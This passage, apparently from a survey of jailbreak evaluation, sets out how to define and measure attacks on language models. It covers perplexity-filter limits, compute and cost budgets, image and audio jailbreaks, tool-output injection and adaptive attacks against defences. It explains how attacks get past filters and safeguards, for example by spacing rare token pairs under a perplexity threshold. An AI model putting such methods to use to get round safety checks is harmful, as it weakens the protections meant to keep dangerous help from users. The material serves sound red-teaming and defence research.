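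Boreiko and colleagues instead counted pairs of neighbouring tokens, called bigrams, in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts. The probability of a token given the one before it is the number of times the pair occurs, divided by the number of times the first token occurs. They add one to every pair's count so that unseen pairs don't have probability zero. For a window of eight tokens $w_1, \dots, w_8$, which contains seven pairs, the perplexity is

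$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

Perplexity here is the geometric mean of how surprising each token pair is. A prompt passes if every eight-token window has a perplexity below 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of normal text meets.

To see what this permits, suppose ordinary pairs have probability 1/100 and very rare ones have probability one in a billion. With *k* rare pairs in the window,

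$$\text{PPL} = \left(100^{\,7-k} \times 10^{\,9k}\right)^{1/7} = 10^{\,2+k}.$$

Seven ordinary pairs have a perplexity of 100, and replacing one with a rare pair multiplies it by ten. Two rare pairs raise it to 10,000, which passes, but three raise it to 100,000, which fails. So nearly 30% of the pairs in a passing prompt could be extremely rare if they were spread out. The measure also depends only on neighbouring tokens, so a passing prompt may still be gibberish to a human.

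The other conditions are a safety system prompt, taken from Llama 2 and used for every model, and a count of the computation each attack needs. Boreiko and colleagues tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on 300 harmful requests. They first ran five attacks without the perplexity limit, then adapted each attack to produce only prompts within it.

| Attack | Aims for fluent text | Average success without the limit | Average success after adaptation |
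|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | No | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | No | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Yes | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Yes | 10% | 10% |

The filter reduced the success of PRS and GCG to almost zero when the attacks weren't adapted to it. Once adapted, they still outperformed the three attacks that aim for fluent text, so their strength depended less on strange wording than the results without adaptation suggested.

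The limit's effect differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. It cut the success rate of PRS from 82% to 63% on Llama 2 7B, but only from 97% to 96% on Llama 3.1 8B. Boreiko and colleagues found that the original attack on the newer model already used more common pairs, and suggest that Meta may have trained that model against gibberish prompts.

A stricter threshold has more effect. When the filter rejected one normal text in twenty instead of one in a thousand, PRS's attack success rate on Llama 2 7B stayed around 25% or lower in a test with 50 requests. But many services would find that rejection rate unacceptable.

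Which prompts the filter treats as natural also depends on the text used to compute its counts, which was officially all English. Boreiko and colleagues translated their 300 requests and passed them through the filter at its normal setting. It rejected 0.3% of the English requests, 29.0% of the German, 37.7% of the French and 68.7% of the Finnish. It rejected none of the Chinese or Korean requests, probably more because of how the tokenizer splits those scripts than because of how natural the sentences are. A multilingual service couldn't use this filter without changes, and a threat model based on it would exclude many prompts that ordinary people write.

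### Counting computation, attempts and hours

Boreiko and colleagues measure computation in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps, because the count doesn't depend on the hardware. They used it to compare their filter with one based on the target's own perplexity, running PRS against Llama 2 7B on 50 requests.

| Filter | Success rate | Median operations per attack |
|---|---|---|
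| None | 90% | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Bigram perplexity | 62% | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Target's own perplexity | 62% | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ |

The adversary succeeded equally often against both filters, but the attack needed about four and a half times as much computation against the second as against the first. Boreiko and colleagues regard this as a false sense of security, because a researcher with a fixed computing budget might run out before the attack worked and mistake the need for more computation for robustness.

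These attacks need too little computation for that to be a useful defence, although a large enough requirement could be one. A data-centre GPU that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish the less demanding attack in about nine minutes and the other in about 39. Both times would be shorter in practice, because the published operation counts leave out a standard technique for reusing earlier calculations.

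A count of operations leaves out human work, such as writing the template that PRS relies on. Outsiders also can't count operations for a closed model, because they don't know how much computation each reply takes.

For closed services, researchers more often limit the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attempt may involve several messages, and some of the attacks come from public competitions. In November 2026, the success rates for attacks seeking help with chemical weapons were 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

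Few adversaries would stop after one attempt. If they sent each attack ten times, with independent results, the chance of at least one break would be at most 44% for Gemini 4 Neon and 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra. It would be lower if a few attacks accounted for most of the breaks, because repeating an attack that never works gains nothing. An adversary who learned from each refusal might exceed both figures. A single-attempt rate is good for ranking models, but it doesn't measure how well they resist a persistent user.

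Hours of expert time are a closer measure of the effort a serious adversary needs. Davies reports that models with open weights were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, and that scores on capability benchmarks explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so a more capable model is not reliably safer. But measurements in hours are hard to reproduce, because a team with different skills would get different times, and an expert who has broken one model may reuse the method on the next.

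### Putting a price on a jailbreak

Some of these costs can be combined by measuring them in money. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking, estimates what it costs to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as a method that works for at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

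Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks from papers, code repositories and online communities, and rewrote most of them because developers tend to patch the exact wording of popular prompts. The blocks can form more than 100 million valid combinations. They drew 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. Some of the blocks turn text into images, so the leaderboard doesn't fit a strictly text-only threat model.

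Testing began with eight requests in each domain, because trying all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken 540,000 trials per model. Combinations that succeeded on at least half of the eight went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to all 72 in the domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one by random search |
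|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

Because the two pools differ in size, the counts understate the value of expertise. For Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The random-search prices therefore apply to an adversary who has good tools but doesn't know how to use them.

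The lower bound for the other two models comes from a standard statistical rule. If 0.3% of all combinations worked, the chance of drawing 1,000 at random and finding none that worked would be $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%. Timm and colleagues can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three in a thousand work, and they convert this rate into a minimum cost. The bound applies only to random search with their toolkit. They excluded all attacks that adapt their prompts to the target's replies, although they say such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets. An attacker using one might succeed for less than $14,000 or fail after spending far more.

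The prices also depend on what counts as finding a jailbreak. The $58 is simply the total spent on Grok 4.5 divided by the number of universal jailbreaks. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues estimate the cost for an adversary who needs only one but wants to be sure that it is reliable. This adversary tries each candidate on eight requests and, if it succeeds on at least half, continues to 103. That is enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

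$$\text{cost} = c \times \big[\,8 + s\,(103 - 8)\,\big] \times \frac{1}{w} \times r,$$

where *c* is the price of one attempt, *s* is the share of candidates that pass the first test, *w* is the share that pass both, and *r* is a factor of at least 1 that raises the cost when the successful candidates are near-duplicates of each other. With *c* = $0.05, *s* = 0.1, *w* = 0.02 and *r* = 2, the cost is $87.50. Skipping the first test and running all 103 requests on every candidate would raise it to $515.

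For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, this method gives a price of $206, or $954 without the first test. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses the simple average and gives $24 for the same model and domain. All three figures come from the same experiment, so a price can't be interpreted without knowing how it was calculated. The ranking is more stable than the prices. When Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula, Grok 4.5 was always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

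In the technical report, each of the 63 jailbreaks was universal in at least one domain, but none was universal in biology. These results don't fully support the announcement's further claim that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain.

The lack of universal biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may partly reflect errors by the automated judge. When Timm and colleagues compared the judge with human labels, it missed a third of the real jailbreaks in biology. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even one that worked for all 72 biological requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The judge can't miss that many for every jailbreak, because ten of the expert's combinations passed the threshold on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal jailbreaks is weak evidence that the two newer models have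 strong safeguards in biology.

Each estimate covers what the provider charges for the attempts but not the work of building the toolkit, and FAR.AI cautions against reading the figures as market prices. The estimates also make expensive models look more secure, since a company that doubled its prices would double the cost of a jailbreak without improving its safeguards. The number of attempts would be a fairer way to compare safeguards.

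The prices also don't reflect the risk of getting caught. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, one in every 56 random combinations was a universal jailbreak, and screening each combination took 40 requests, so an adversary would send about 2,200 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks before finding one. If the provider suspended accounts for such requests, the search could be much harder than one would expect from the $278 price.

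### Choosing a limit

The right limit depends on what a study wants to establish.

| Limit | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Showing that a system can fail | A failed search proves little |
| Natural text | Testing a service that blocks unusual text | Depends on the language and the threshold |
| Computation | Comparing automated attacks on open-weight models | Ignores human work |
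| Attempts | Services that can detect and suspend attackers | An attempt may be one message or a long conversation |
| Expert time | Tracking whether a developer's safeguards improve | Hard for another team to reproduce |
| Money | Estimating what an attacker with a given toolkit would spend | Depends on the toolkit and the provider's prices |

Requiring natural text shrinks the set of prompts the adversary can use, so a jailbreak that meets this requirement also works for an unlimited adversary. A budget restricts the search but not the set of prompts, so the result depends on the search method as well as the target. For example, the expert and the random search used the same building blocks, but the expert's combinations were 12 times as likely to work on Grok 4.5.

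Researchers who use a budget should report success at several budget sizes, because readers have different adversaries in mind. Reporting only one can be misleading. In the earlier example, 392 attempts raised the success rate from 1% to 98%.

A threat model can also combine limits, as long as each is justified. A company testing a chatbot that has no perplexity filter has no reason to exclude gibberish, but it might reasonably limit effort: "The adversary may send any text, using one account until the provider suspends it, and has $500 for API charges and 40 hours of one experienced tester's time." If the tester finds nothing, the company can claim that the chatbot withstood that tester for 40 hours, but not that no jailbreak exists.

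## Limiting the scope to text: why multimodal jailbreaks are set aside

Text, images, audio and video are modalities, or kinds of input. Papers that exclude multimodal jailbreaks seldom explain why. In SelfDefend, Wang and colleagues give them one sentence, calling them "outside the scope of this paper". Yin and colleagues exclude them along with poisoned training data and injection through tools, also without giving a reason.

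Maple and colleagues give a reason for excluding multimodal jailbreaks in their MLCommons benchmark of October 2026. They write that attacks involving images need "different access assumptions, modalities, and evaluation protocols", and they describe the restriction to text as the scope of this release, which later releases may widen. The word "modalities" only restates the exclusion, but access and evaluation are real difficulties.

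An adversary can use an image only if the service accepts image uploads. Some image attacks also need access that the usual labels don't describe. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023), an early attack on models that read pictures, needed access only to the vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Some developers build on a public encoder, so an adversary might have the whole encoder but no other part of the system.

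Evaluation changes because a judge that reads a response and a goal may no longer have enough information. A text judge can't assess a picture that the model produces. Whether an answer is harmful can also depend on parts of the input that a transcript leaves out. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that take speech as input, includes a question about using a power drill, asked once in an adult's voice and once in a child's. The words are the same, so a judge that sees only text can't tell that the child should have been sent to an adult. GPT-4o-Audio answered every request in a child's voice as if an adult had asked. Few people would call a child's honest question a jailbreak, but a judge for spoken jailbreaks would need access to the same kind of cue.

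Another reason to set multimodal jailbreaks aside, though papers rarely mention it, is that testing them takes many more runs. *MUSE* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for testing multimodal models, sent 200 harmful goals to six models in every modality each model accepted. This took about 4,800 runs, whereas text alone would have taken 1,200.

### Discrete tokens and continuous pixels

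The main technical difference is that text is discrete, while images and sound are nearly continuous. A language model doesn't compute with tokens directly. It first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. If $e(t)$ is the vector for token $t$, and $F$ is the part of the model that turns a sequence of vectors into a next-token distribution, then

$$\text{LLM}(t_1, \dots, t_n) = F\big(e(t_1), \dots, e(t_n)\big).$$

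With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position in a text prompt can hold one of only 100,000 vectors.

A picture takes another route. In the open models that Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, describe, a vision encoder converts the picture into numbers, and a further component, the projection, converts those into vectors of the kind the language model reads. If the picture $v$ becomes the vectors $g_1(v), \dots, g_m(v)$, the next-token distribution is

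$$F\big(g_1(v), \dots, g_m(v), e(t_1), \dots, e(t_n)\big).$$

The vectors a model computes from a picture needn't match any token, so the map from $\mathcal{T}^*$ to $\Delta(\mathcal{T})$ describes the model's behaviour only when there is no picture. Models that process speech directly have an audio encoder that similarly turns sound into vectors.

An adversary with white-box access can follow gradients towards vectors that make a harmful response more likely. In text, the improved vector usually belongs to no token, so the adversary has to switch to a real token and may lose the improvement. Suppose a single number represents a position in the input, and the only two tokens available have the values 0 and 1. The chance of success is 10% at 0, 90% at 0.4 and 5% at 1. The gradient at 0 correctly points towards larger values, but the only larger value available is 1, where the chance of success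 is lower. A pixel's brightness can take 256 values between 0 and 1, including 102/255, or 0.4, so an adversary who controls a pixel could use that value.

An adversary has this advantage only if they can compute gradients on a copy of the target or on a similar model. For a user of a closed service, who can't do this, an image is just another type of input.

### What the first comparison found

In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues ran experiments on models that are now obsolete. They used two existing white-box text attacks, each allowed to change up to 30 tokens, to try to make Vicuna write short toxic phrases. The attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time. The researchers then attacked small open models that accept images, two of which were built on Vicuna, and succeeded every time.

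The comparison somewhat overstates the strength of image attacks, because the adversary could alter the image without limit. The objective was also easier than fulfilling a harmful goal, since a response counted as a success if it contained the chosen phrase anywhere. In one case Vicuna swore at the user, then said it was joking and offered to help.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text attacks would succeed where existing ones had failed against Vicuna. They tested the existing attacks on problems built for GPT-2, an older model, in which brute-force search had already found a prompt that worked. The better text attack solved 11% of these problems, and 31% when it could change ten times as many tokens. Since it missed prompts known to exist, its failures against Vicuna were weak evidence that Vicuna could resist text attacks.

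The large gap between image and text attacks in 2023 reflected how poor text search was at the time. Harmful prompts are harder to find in text because it is discrete, but they still exist. Later work supports this explanation. GCG, a stronger text attack, appeared within weeks, and another, PRS, reached a success rate of 89% in Boreiko and colleagues' tests.

### The same goals through text, pictures and speech

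Comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are more useful for judging the exclusion today. The best-controlled ones change only the format of the request. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues presented each of their 200 goals as typed text, as words in a picture, as synthetic speech, and as a video combining picture and speech, without using any jailbreak technique. The table gives the share of requests each model refused, with a range for video because they combined the picture and speech in two ways.

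| Model | Text | Audio | Image | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | Not accepted | 96% | Not accepted |
| GPT-4o | 96% | Not accepted | 71% | Not accepted |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 93% | 94% | 90–91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 95% | 96% | 92–93% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 99% | 96% | 92–94% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 95% | 97% | 94–98% |

GPT-4o's 71% refusal rate for pictures probably isn't much of a weakness, because none of its valid responses to pictures fully complied and unusable replies don't count as refusals. For the other models, no modality lowered the refusal rate by more than seven percentage points compared with text.

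Wang, Lin and colleagues also ran two multi-message attacks twice, once in text only and once switching modality between messages. Switching produced no statistically reliable increase in success in any of 24 comparisons, and the clearest change was a 12-point drop for GPT-4o. The choice of attack mattered far more. Plain typed requests drew full compliance 3% of the time on average, while PAIR, which also works entirely in text, reached 75%.

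All of this concerns words moved from one channel to another. Wang, Lin and colleagues didn't test attacks that exploit the picture or the sound itself, and they list this as a limitation.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) used more varied prompts, written by professional testers. Half of the 726 prompts included an image, and each of those had a text-only equivalent. Some images contained the harmful words, some showed something harmful, and others were innocuous but accompanied a harmful request. People rated the responses, and a prompt counted as successful if it drew any harmful content.

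The prompts with images succeeded 27% of the time on GPT-5, 19% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% on Qwen Omni. The text versions came within two points of these figures, a difference chance could easily explain with 363 prompts of each kind. On Pixtral Large, the text versions succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 50% for images.

These patterns don't last from one release to the next. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), from an earlier phase of the same project, reported success rates on GPT-4o of 8% with images and 30% without. For GPT-5, the gap had closed because image prompts had become much more effective. Ford and colleagues give different GPT-4o figures in one passage, but the changes they report between the two models fit the 2025 table.

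### When a typed jailbreak is read aloud

In *The Alignment Curse*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing text jailbreaks still work when a synthetic voice reads them. They used three text attacks to create prompts for the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, then gave the text and spoken versions to five models that accept both. StrongREJECT's grader scored each response from 0 to 1 for how specifically and convincingly it met the request.

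The typed attacks averaged between 0.71 and 0.87, and the spoken versions between 0.45 and 0.70. Plain requests scored about 0.05 whether typed or spoken. Attacks designed for audio averaged at most 0.62, so an attacker who could type would have done better with an ordinary text jailbreak.

Chen and colleagues also explain when a spoken version should work. Inside the model, a typed prompt and its spoken version each produce a representation, which is a set of numbers that later layers use to generate the response. Let δ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two kinds of representation over a set of prompts. This is a measure of how easy they are to tell apart, and it is zero if they are distributed identically. They prove that the probabilities of an unsafe response satisfy

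$$\big|\Pr\nolimits_{\text{audio}}(\text{unsafe}) - \Pr\nolimits_{\text{text}}(\text{unsafe})\big| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\delta/2}.$$

The same limit applies to an average score between 0 and 1, so it can be compared with their measurements for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. The last column below comes from putting their estimates of δ into the formula.

| Attack | Score when typed | Score when spoken | Difference | Estimated δ | Largest difference allowed |
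|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 3.33 | No limit |

When δ is 2 or more, the formula allows a difference of 1, so it rules nothing out. ReNeLLM's prompts depend on precise formatting, which speech tends to lose. On InteractiveOmni, another of the five models, δ was above 3 for all three attacks, and PAP's score fell from 0.83 to 0.35.

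The estimates of δ are approximate, but the result lets a text-only study support some conclusions about speech. If a model represents speech and text in nearly the same way, a low success rate for typed prompts implies a fairly low rate for the same prompts read aloud, though this does not extend to recordings that have no typed equivalent.

Chen and colleagues also consider an adversary who can only speak, as with many voice assistants. They selected text prompts that had already worked on one model and played them to four others, where the three text attacks averaged 0.48 to 0.71. Two audio-only attacks averaged 0.21 and 0.27. The comparison somewhat favors the text attacks, because the audio attacks were tested on every goal and the text attacks only with prompts that had already worked. Still, text jailbreaks are clearly useful to an adversary who can't type.

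### Where other modalities did much worse

Some tests find larger gaps between text and image attacks. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) at the AI security company Enkrypt AI report that plain text requests almost never succeeded, while image attacks succeeded up to 89% of the time on Llama 4 models for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On GPT-4o and GLM-4.5V, image attacks peaked at 17–24% for the same subject.

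The 89% doesn't measure the effect of using images, because the image attacks disguised the request and the text version didn't. A fair comparison would have disguised the request in text as well. Plain speech comes closer to testing modality alone. It succeeded on 25% of the weapons questions for GPT-4o-Audio and 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Kumar and colleagues use plain speech as the baseline for their audio attacks and give no typed baseline for those models, so these results don't establish how much the voice contributed.

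*VoxSafeBench* provides a typed baseline through matched tests in text and speech, and the results depend on the kind of harm. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of plainly harmful requests in typed English and 92.1% in clear speech. But when Wang, Liu and colleagues asked it to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers and API keys, it restated the secret 24% of the time in text and 78–81% in speech. Several open models restated secrets about as often in text as in speech. A result for one model and one kind of request therefore can't be used as a general correction for leaving out other modalities.

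Text jailbreaks are mature, and in these studies they often work better than image or speech jailbreaks. But for some requests a model can be weaker in another modality, which a text-only study can't detect.

### What a text-only result leaves open

The objective can be extended to images by enlarging the set of inputs. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of images a system accepts, so that an input $x$ can be any sequence of tokens and images, and let $M(x)$ be the distribution of the system's responses. Then

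$$\sup_{x \in (\mathcal{T} \cup \mathcal{I})^*} \Pr_{R \sim M(x)}\big[\text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}\big] \;\geq\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{T}^*} \Pr_{R \sim M(P)}\big[\text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}\big].$$

An attacker who may send images can still send text alone, so permission to send images, like any other permission to send inputs, can't lower the supremum.

If $s_{\text{text}}$ is the supremum of the success rate over inputs without images and $s_{\text{image}}$ is the supremum over inputs with at least one image, the full system's supremum is the larger of the two, so $s_{\text{text}}$ alone doesn't determine it. Suppose somebody proved that no text prompt could succeed more than 2% of the time. The full system's supremum would be at most 2% if images were no more effective, but at least 90% if some image worked 90% of the time.

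Leaving out images matters more for papers about defences than for papers about attacks. A typed prompt that jailbreaks a model still works when the adversary can also upload images, but a defence that blocks typed prompts may not block attacks that use images.

Both sides of the inequality must refer to the same system and judge. It doesn't imply that a model trained to read images is less safe than its text-only predecessor, since the extra training may have changed how the model handles text. It also assumes that a user can send text by itself, which isn't possible with a device that accepts only audio.

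An adversary who can use both text and images is at least as strong as one limited to text, but measured success rates needn't reflect this. For example, text attacks succeeded more often than image attacks on Pixtral Large. Those rates average over fixed lists of prompts, whereas the adversary's strength is a supremum, which depends on the best prompt of each kind. The claim also holds for an adversary with a limited budget, as long as it may spend the whole budget on text if text works better.

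Adding an image to an unchanged text prompt can change a model's response. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which read both images and text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 90.7% of harmful text requests sent alone, but only 76.9% of the same requests when a harmful image was added. In about half of the cases where it switched from refusing to complying, it mentioned the image first. Five of the ten models still refused more than 90% of the requests, whatever the image.

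The omission matters because leading models now commonly accept more than text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 takes images, and Gemini 3 Flash takes images, audio and video. FAR.AI's leaderboard used some image attacks on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A company's app and its API can accept different inputs, so a study should list the accepted inputs with the adversary's other permissions.

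Older targets raise the same issue. Wang and colleagues describe Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the six models they protected with SelfDefend, as a text-based model, but it could also read images. Their results for it therefore apply only to typed prompts.

### Borderline inputs

Whether an input falls within a text-only scope depends on what reaches the language model and on who can put it there.

| Input | What reaches the language model | Within a text-only scope? |
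|---|---|---|
| Encoded or enciphered text | Tokens | Yes |
| Words shown in a picture | Vectors from an image encoder | No |
| Speech that the service transcribes first | Tokens | Usually |
| Speech that the model processes directly | Vectors from an audio encoder | No |
| Uploaded file | Tokens, images or both | Depends on how the service converts it |
| Output from a tool | Tokens, images or both | Depends on the study's rules for tools |

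Encoded text is the simplest case because it is still a sequence of tokens and therefore belongs to $\mathcal{T}^*$. Maple and colleagues count encoding among the ways to disguise a text prompt, and Wang and colleagues include encoded and encrypted requests in their survey of text jailbreaks.

Models often treat words in a picture like typed words. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, models refused 61–100% of pictures containing harmful words and 10–93% of harmful pictures without them, when a neutral question accompanied both. The models probably read the words, which triggers their safety training for text. But the attack is still multimodal, because the adversary needs permission to upload a picture and the words arrive through the image encoder. If the service instead extracted the words with separate software and passed on only the resulting text, the language model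 would read them as ordinary text tokens.

Transcription works the same way for speech. Let *tr*(*a*) be the transcript of a recording *a*, and θ(*P*) the probability that a text prompt *P* succeeds. Every transcript is a text prompt, so

$$\sup_{a}\, \theta\big(tr(a)\big) \;\leq\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{T}^*} \theta(P).$$

A guarantee covering all text would therefore cover such a voice product, even if the adversary manipulated the recording to produce an odd transcript. This holds only if the voice product has the same system prompt and filters as the text product, and the filters check transcripts as well as typed messages.

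A model that processes sound directly can receive information that a transcript leaves out. In some *VoxSafeBench* recordings, an unsafe request overlapped a harmless one in the foreground. Depending on the model, 47% to 82% of the unsafe responses to these recordings involved a request that the same model had handled safely when it was asked alone. This indicates that the overlap itself caused many of the failures. These percentages are not success rates, and one model responded unsafely to only 5% of the English recordings.

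Whether an uploaded file counts as text input depends on how the service processes it. A chatbot may extract the document's text, turn each page into an image, or do both. A study that allows uploads should say which conversion the service uses, or that the testers couldn't find out.

Tool outputs can be entirely text without being part of the user's message. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that refusals dropped sharply when an unsafe instruction came from a tool's output instead of the user. Restricting a study to text doesn't exclude this case, so researchers who leave it out have to say so, as Yin and colleagues and Maple and colleagues do.

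A product isn't necessarily text-only just because its users can only type, since a tool can also bring in images. If a typed request makes an assistant open a web page and view a screenshot of it, the page's author, who may also be the user, can show the model a picture.

### Deciding whether the exclusion is sound

A study can soundly leave out multimodal jailbreaks if only text can reach the language model or if its conclusions cover only typed prompts.

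A customer-service bot meets the first condition if it accepts only typed messages and has no tools that return images. The model behind it may be able to read images, but users can't send it any. If the company later adds photo uploads, the earlier results will cover only typed messages.

A study of a multimodal chatbot can still meet the second criterion if it limits its conclusions to text. Researchers who compare two text filters, or ask whether a new training method makes text jailbreaks harder to find, don't need to test image inputs. They should name the types of input they left out, because readers may not know that the chatbot accepts them.

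Excluding multimodal jailbreaks becomes misleading when a result for typed prompts is presented as a claim about the whole product. Suppose a defence reduces the success rate of typed jailbreaks from 30% to 1% on a chatbot that also accepts photographs. The claim "The defence makes the chatbot resistant to jailbreaks" would go beyond the evidence, especially if the defence checks only the typed part of each message. In that case, an accurate version would be: "The defence reduced the success rate of the typed jailbreaks we tested from 30% to 1%. The chatbot also accepts images, which we did not test and which the defence does not inspect."

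## Measuring success under the stated threat model

An experiment gives only a lower bound on what the best adversary could do, because researchers can try only a tiny share of the prompts that a typical threat model allows. That bound can rise substantially when they try more versions of the same attack. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran two adjustable black-box attacks on small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests. The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one setting worked.

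| Attack and model | Settings | Average setting | Best setting | Any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 9 | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR, Qwen3 0.6B | 9 | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Second attack, Mistral 7B | 36 | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Second attack, Qwen3 0.6B | 36 | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Second attack, Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 3% | 17% | 43% |

For the second attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a paper could report 3%, 17% or 43%. The 43% figure is the closest to what an adversary who keeps trying could achieve. But it is based on 36 attempts instead of one, so part of the increase may come from repetition alone, and the judge has 36 chances to wrongly flag a harmless response as harmful.

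Picking the best prompt from many can also inflate its measured success rate. Suppose 1,000 prompts each work 10% of the time, and a tester samples ten responses to each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one prompt will succeed five or more times and so appear to work at least half the time. The tester can remove this error by measuring the chosen prompt's success rate on fresh responses.

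An inconsistent judge has a similar effect. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked judges for ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". This lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they set the judges' temperature to zero, so it came from judges changing their verdicts. This setting makes verdicts repeatable but no more accurate.

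### Defences tested on fixed prompts

Weak attacks are a bigger problem in papers about defences, because they make the defence look better. Many of these papers take prompts that worked on an undefended model and count how many still work on the defended one. Chao and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. They say a proper test needs adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence.

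*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* used 20 fixed prompts to test a safety reminder in the system prompt. On Mistral 7B, the number of successful prompts fell from ten to two. With only 20 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate with the reminder is about 1% to 32%. That range applies only to prompts like those 20, and an adversary who knew about the reminder could write different ones.

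*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much difference adaptive testing can make. The researchers tested 12 published defences, choosing for each the attack they thought most likely to beat it. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12. Two defences that had let through as little as 1% of a standard set of attacks let through more than 95% of the adaptive ones, and a third went from 2% to 96%. A filter that was among the more resistant defences still failed 71% of the time.

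Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, two against jailbreaks and ten against prompt injection. Their jailbreak attacks had success rates of up to 98% against one defence and 100% against the other. The paper is therefore better evidence that fixed tests are misleading than that jailbreak defences in general fail.

Much of the increase in attack success over earlier tests came from searching harder rather than from adapting the attack to the defence. One defence relies on a prompt that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. An automated search beat this defence 76% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge.

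More than 500 people competed to break the defences. On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time, but a typical participant alone may have done much worse.

Nasr and colleagues conclude that a low attack success rate on a small fixed test means little. Surviving an automated adaptive attack is necessary but not sufficient for a defence to count as robust. They write that an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They advise researchers who propose a defence to spend time trying to break it by hand, and to make it easy for others to try.

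Nasr and colleagues assumed computing power that few real attackers have, but they wanted to know whether an adversary could break each defence, not how hard it would be. A defence that fails their test may still be worth using, and they accept that filters stop some unsophisticated attacks. But no one can claim that such a defence holds against every possible prompt.

### Success per attempt, per goal and per adversary

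The per-attempt success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed. The per-goal rate is the share of goals that the adversary achieves at least once within a set number of attempts. The per-adversary rate is the chance that an adversary gets what it wants, which depends on what would satisfy it and how it uses its attempts.

These rates can differ widely. Suppose three models each give a harmful response to 1% of attempts, averaged over the same 100 goals. Model A does so 1% of the time for every goal. Model B does so 2% of the time for half the goals and never for the rest. Model C does so every time for one goal and never for the others.

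| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Goals achieved within 100 attempts each | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| Chance of at least one success when trying each goal once | 63% | 64% | 100% |

Model C has by far the lowest per-goal success rate, so an adversary who wants instructions for a particular weapon would probably fail, but one who would accept any harmful response is certain to succeed. Researchers should therefore state which adversary their success rate applies to.

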